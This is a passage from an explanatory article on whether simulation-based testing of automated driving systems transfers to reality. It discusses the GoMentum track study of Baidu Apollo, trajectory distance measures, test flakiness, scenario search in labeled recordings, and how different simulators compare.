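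The improvement is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. If a radar does not meet its specification, some scenes that ScenicProver counts as passed may be failures. The brake example also uses simple sensor models that add errors to the true distance, so no neural network processed images.

ScenicProver treats its pieces of evidence as independent and multiplies their confidence levels. This hardly matters in the brake example, because two results with 99.9% confidence each give 99.8% together, and the figure would still be at least 99.8% without independence.

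The proofs for the brake took a lot of work by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. A separate program checks each proof and would catch the tool's mistakes, but it cannot check whether the assumptions are true. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the differences between simulation and reality to future work.

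## Whether simulated failures occur in reality

A failure rate measured in a simulator applies to the simulated car, and the real one may fail more or less often. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not happen in reality, and it wastes engineers' time. False confidence arises when real failures do not appear in the simulator, which is worse because a dangerous car may reach the road.

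The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020).

### From 1,294 simulations to seven track tests

The car was a Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner, cameras and precise satellite positioning. It ran version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo, released in January 2019, which uses neural networks to find obstacles in the laser data. For the simulations, the researchers built a digital copy of part of the site from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs.

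In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 metre per second, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program drew three values uniformly at random:

- the delay before the pedestrian sets off, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating, from 4 to 7 metres
- the length of the hesitation, from 1 to 3 seconds

The requirement was G(distance > 2.5), in metres. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and 2% of them, or about 26, violated it.

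With only three values to consider, the researchers could choose track tests from plots of the robustness value. Most failures formed one cluster, in which the pedestrian walked only a short way before hesitating. Others occurred after long delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce. The researchers picked two failures from the cluster (F1 and F2), three passes close to it (M1 to M3, for "marginal") and two passes surrounded by other passes (S1 and S2). "Marginal" describes a test's neighbours, not its own score, so M3 could keep the car further from the pedestrian in simulation (5.85 metres) than S1 did.

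On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could not start by itself after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
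| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe. In the first run of F1, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and finally hit it. This was the only collision. Two other runs had smaller recorded distances without a collision because the monitor measured from the centre of the car. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, 14 were safe.

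### What 23 runs can support

Five of the eight simulated failures (62.5%) also occurred in reality, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 91%. The simulator's failures could therefore be mostly false alarms or nearly all real. Of the 15 simulated passes, 14 were also passes in reality, with an interval of 68% to 99.8%.

The simulator's results seem to have had some predictive value. If they were unrelated to the track results, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among the eight runs of F1 and F2 less than 1% of the time. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, and those eight were repeats of only two tests. If we count tests instead of runs, three of the seven produced at least one unsafe run, and both simulated failures were among those three, which would happen by chance one time in seven.

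The 62.5% figure also applies only to the cluster that F1 and F2 came from. Nobody tested failures after long delays on the track, so they might transfer better or worse.

The result for simulated passes is harder to extend to the other simulations. About 1,268 of the 1,294 tests passed in simulation. If one in 15 of those would have been unsafe on the track, they would include about 85 real failures, compared with 16 among the simulated failures. The true number is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs came from tests chosen for being close to failures. None of the five runs of S1 and S2 was unsafe, but five runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate, and one came within 29 centimetres of the 2.5-metre limit.

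The method worked well for choosing track tests. Six of the 23 track runs were unsafe. If 2% of random track runs were unsafe, as in the simulator, 23 of them would include fewer than one unsafe run on average, but the researchers ran no random track tests for comparison.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Two runs can get the same verdict and still differ greatly, so Fremont and colleagues also compared the car's path over time. Because the dummy was triggered by hand, its movements on the track did not exactly match the plan. The researchers therefore took the actual timings from the recordings of four track runs and simulated each run five times.

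Their first measure, the Skorokhod distance, finds the worst disagreement between two runs. It allows one run to be shifted or stretched in time, but counts the shift as part of the disagreement:

distance = min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ )

Here x and y are the two paths, and r matches each moment in one run with a moment in the other without changing their order. Suppose two cars drive the same straight road at 5 metres per second, one a second behind the other, so they are always 5 metres apart. A shift of one second would line them up but give a value of 1, while a shift of 0.83 seconds leaves a gap of only 0.83 metres. Ignoring the start and end of the drive, the Skorokhod distance is therefore about 0.83.

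The second measure, dynamic time warping, does not penalise shifts in time. The normalised version used here averages the distance between matched points, so the result is 1 if two paths differ by a metre everywhere, but close to 0 if they differ by a metre at only one point out of many.

| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, track to simulation | Time warping, between simulations |
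|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

None of the seven tests is called S3, so that label is presumably a mistake.

The Skorokhod distance puts metres and seconds on one scale, so a value of 5.85 could come from a gap of 5.85 metres or a time shift of 5.85 seconds between matched moments. The much lower time-warping values suggest that the cars followed similar paths, and that the large disagreements were limited to part of the run or were mainly due to timing. The paths differed partly because Apollo would not start from the real car's position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move the starting point slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not accurately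 model the effect of a slight slope.

If engineers could prove that the Skorokhod distance never exceeds some small bound, they could also transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the real car, provided the simulated runs met the requirement by a large enough margin. A gap of 5 to 11 is far too large for this, because the best of the seven tests met its requirement by only 3.45 metres in simulation.

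### Why identical simulations differ

The simulations in each group of five had identical settings, yet the average Skorokhod distance within each group ranged from 1.11 to 3.67. The simulator, LGSVL, is deterministic when the driving software is. Fremont and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator, which did not synchronize the two programs. If a camera image arrives a few milliseconds later, Apollo may plan from an older image, and the car's next position will differ.

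Valle and colleagues, who had to allow for such differences when shortening failing tests, also list floating-point arithmetic and the order in which a computer schedules events as sources of variation in other systems. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In a closed loop, a tiny difference in steering changes the next image and can grow.

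A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a paper about web software, cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky.

Flakiness can look like a gap between simulation and reality. If a test fails in 60% of runs both in the simulator and on the track, the simulated failure rate matches the real one, but one simulated run and one track run will disagree 48% of the time. The comparison of F1's single simulated verdict with its four track runs has this weakness. The researchers later simulated two of those track runs five times each, which could have helped, but the paper does not give the verdicts.

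### What went wrong in the unsafe runs

The researchers replayed the track recordings in Apollo's visualisation program and assigned a likely cause to each of the six unsafe runs:

- Perception caused one, the collision. Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.
- Prediction caused one. Apollo expected the pedestrian to walk around the car, so it judged that moving forward was safe.
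- Planning caused four. Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first.

Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that these are hypotheses. They did not rerun the tests with true positions in place of Apollo's estimates, which would have checked the perception failure.

F1's two unsafe track runs had different causes, perception in one and planning in the other. A simulated failure can therefore recur on the track for a reason unrelated to its original cause. The study analysed causes only for the track runs, so it does not show whether the simulator reproduced the right fault or just a situation that is difficult for Apollo in several ways.

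### Searching recorded drives for a scenario

Checking hundreds of simulated failures on a test track takes too much work, but developers already own large collections of labelled recordings, and some may contain the same situations. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds those recordings. Earlier work from the same group could search for an arrangement of objects, such as a car in a particular lane, but not for how the objects behave over time.

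The algorithm searches the labels instead of the images. For every moment, the labels give each object's position, heading and lane, and one or more basic behaviours it may be carrying out, such as following a lane or turning left. A recording matches a Scenic program if the program could have produced some part of the recording that is at least as long as the user specifies. The program must be able to generate the first scene of that part and must permit each later behaviour at the moment it occurs. A scene counts even if the program would almost never generate it.

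In one example, the program describes a car that follows its lane and changes lane when it gets within some distance of a stationary car ahead. The program draws that distance at random from 1 to 15 metres. The recording contains two cars and five moments.

| Distance to the stationary car | What the moving car did | What the program permits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Followed its lane | Following only |
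| 14 m | Followed its lane | Following or changing lane |
| 10 m | Changed lane | Following or changing lane |
| 6 m | Changed lane | Following or changing lane |
| 1.4 m | Followed its lane | Following or changing lane |

Every behaviour in the second column is permitted, so the recording matches. The algorithm gets there in four steps:

1. It turns the behaviour of each object in the program into a state machine.
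2. A logic solver proposes which recorded object plays which part. If it first casts the stationary car as the moving one, the match fails immediately, because the program never lets that car stand still.
3. For each stretch of the required length, the algorithm checks the opening scene and then steps through the recording, keeping only the states that agree with the labels. If an object has no states left, the stretch does not match.
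4. If no stretch matches, the solver proposes another assignment, until one works or none are left.

Kim and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a match exactly when one exists. The proof assumes that the state machines reproduce the program correctly, and it covers only part of the Scenic language. In that part, for example, behaviours cannot store information in variables, so a driver cannot react to something that happened earlier.

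The researchers tested the algorithm on four scenarios with five 20-second videos each, all from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data.

| Method | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic query | 16 of 20 | 0.06 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 20 | 41.19 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 | 9 of 20 | 6.33 seconds |

The comparison is uneven because the algorithm started from finished labels, while the two language models had to interpret the video and point out the right objects. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Twenty videos are also too few to measure accuracy precisely.

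All the algorithm's mistakes came from wrong labels. In one video, a car turned left, but the labelling software switched between "left turn" and "right turn". Crowded scenes also slow the search, because search time grows roughly in proportion to the length of a recording but exponentially with the number of objects. Eight objects can be assigned to eight parts in 40,320 ways, and the search with eight objects timed out after 10 seconds.

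A match only supplies real sensor data from a similar situation, so the developer still has to run the network on that data to see whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, the perception error is real, but the recording cannot show whether the error would cause a crash, because the recorded images stay the same even if the car brakes later. If the network makes no mistake, the simulated failure may still be real, since it might require a particular distance or colour that the recording does not contain.

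When the search finds nothing, the scenario is probably missing from that collection, unless wrong labels have hidden it. If the network was trained on the same collection, the developer can then gather examples of the scenario. An empty search result does not show that the scenario never happens on real roads.

### Which parts of a simulator have to be realistic

A simulator can misrepresent how a car moves or what its sensors record. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these two errors using a small indoor car that had to stay on a track and avoid obstacles. They ran the same tests in four ways: with the real car, in pure simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and with the real car receiving real sensor data with virtual objects drawn into it.

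One driving system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other was modular and found obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and a conventional clustering method. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

| System and course | Real car | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data |
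|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator predicted failures of the neural network on the hard course that did not occur in reality, and it missed real failures in the unfamiliar room. An engineer therefore could not correct its results by assuming it is always too strict or always too lenient.

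Using a real car did not help the neural network as long as the images were simulated, which suggests that perception was the main problem. The researchers confirmed this for the modular system, which completed all eight runs both on the real track and in simulation when they gave it the obstacles' true positions. The simulator also made the radius of the car's left turns 45% too small, but this error in movement affected the outcome less. These are small samples from one toy-sized car, and the results may not carry over to full-size vehicles.

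Test results also differ between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that fails on a road in two simulators but passes on the same road in a third.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use such disagreements to decide which simulator should run each test. They run a sample of scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one, then train a classifier to predict when the verdicts will agree. During the search, they use the fast simulator for scenarios where the classifier predicts a high chance of agreement, and the slow one for the rest. On average, this method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator, with 31% fewer detailed simulations.

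SimFusion reduces the computation needed for searching, but it still uses a simulator as ground truth. Two simulators can agree because both omit the same thing, such as glare on a wet road. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues makes the same point about combining simulators in general.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers can also train a neural network on real recordings to produce sensor data. Some of these networks reconstruct a recorded street and render it from new angles, while others generate new scenes. Their images can look much more realistic than those of a conventional simulator.

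A learned simulator can produce realistic images and still simulate the drive incorrectly. Suppose a recorded car stayed in its lane, but the car under test swerves two metres to the left. The simulator must then generate the camera view from the new position and the reactions of other drivers, neither of which is in the recording. Failures often begin with this kind of departure, so the simulator has the least evidence to work from in the situations testers most need it to get right.

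The review therefore recommends checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. Developers should also run these checks on data that was not used to train the simulator or the driving system. Otherwise, both might do well on familiar streets but fail on new ones.

### How far to rely on simulation

The practical case for simulation is strong. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, note that developers can run simulations before a prototype exists, faster than real time and without endangering anyone. They cite a calculation in which 120 million test cases remained even after a method was used to reduce the number. Running those at GoMentum's pace of 25 a day would take about 13,000 years.

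Simulation is also good for controlled comparisons. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that only one thing changes. It does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. A developer can still use it to learn whether one version of the software handles an unfamiliar obstacle worse than another, though a large enough error in the simulated images could reverse that ranking.

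Few studies have checked whether simulated tests give the correct pass or fail result, which is the argument against relying on them. Of the 235 studies in the review, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. A more realistic image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can change the result if the car would barely have stopped in time. Running more simulations doesn't help, because every run contains the same modelling errors.

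How realistic a simulator must be depends on its purpose. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough to test planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. They consider the gap between simulation and reality unresolved, even with newer simulation techniques.

Accepting a simulated pass requires more trust in the simulator than accepting a simulated failure. Developers can check a failure on a track or against recordings, and if it recurs, it is real regardless of the simulator's flaws. They have nothing specific to check after a pass, so their confidence in it depends on the simulator being right about everything that could have caused a failure.

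The United Nations guidelines on testing automated vehicles recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, combines simulation with physical verification, but its virtual tests may assume perfect perception. The small modular car would have passed such a test, because all its failures on the hard course disappeared when it received the obstacles' correct positions.
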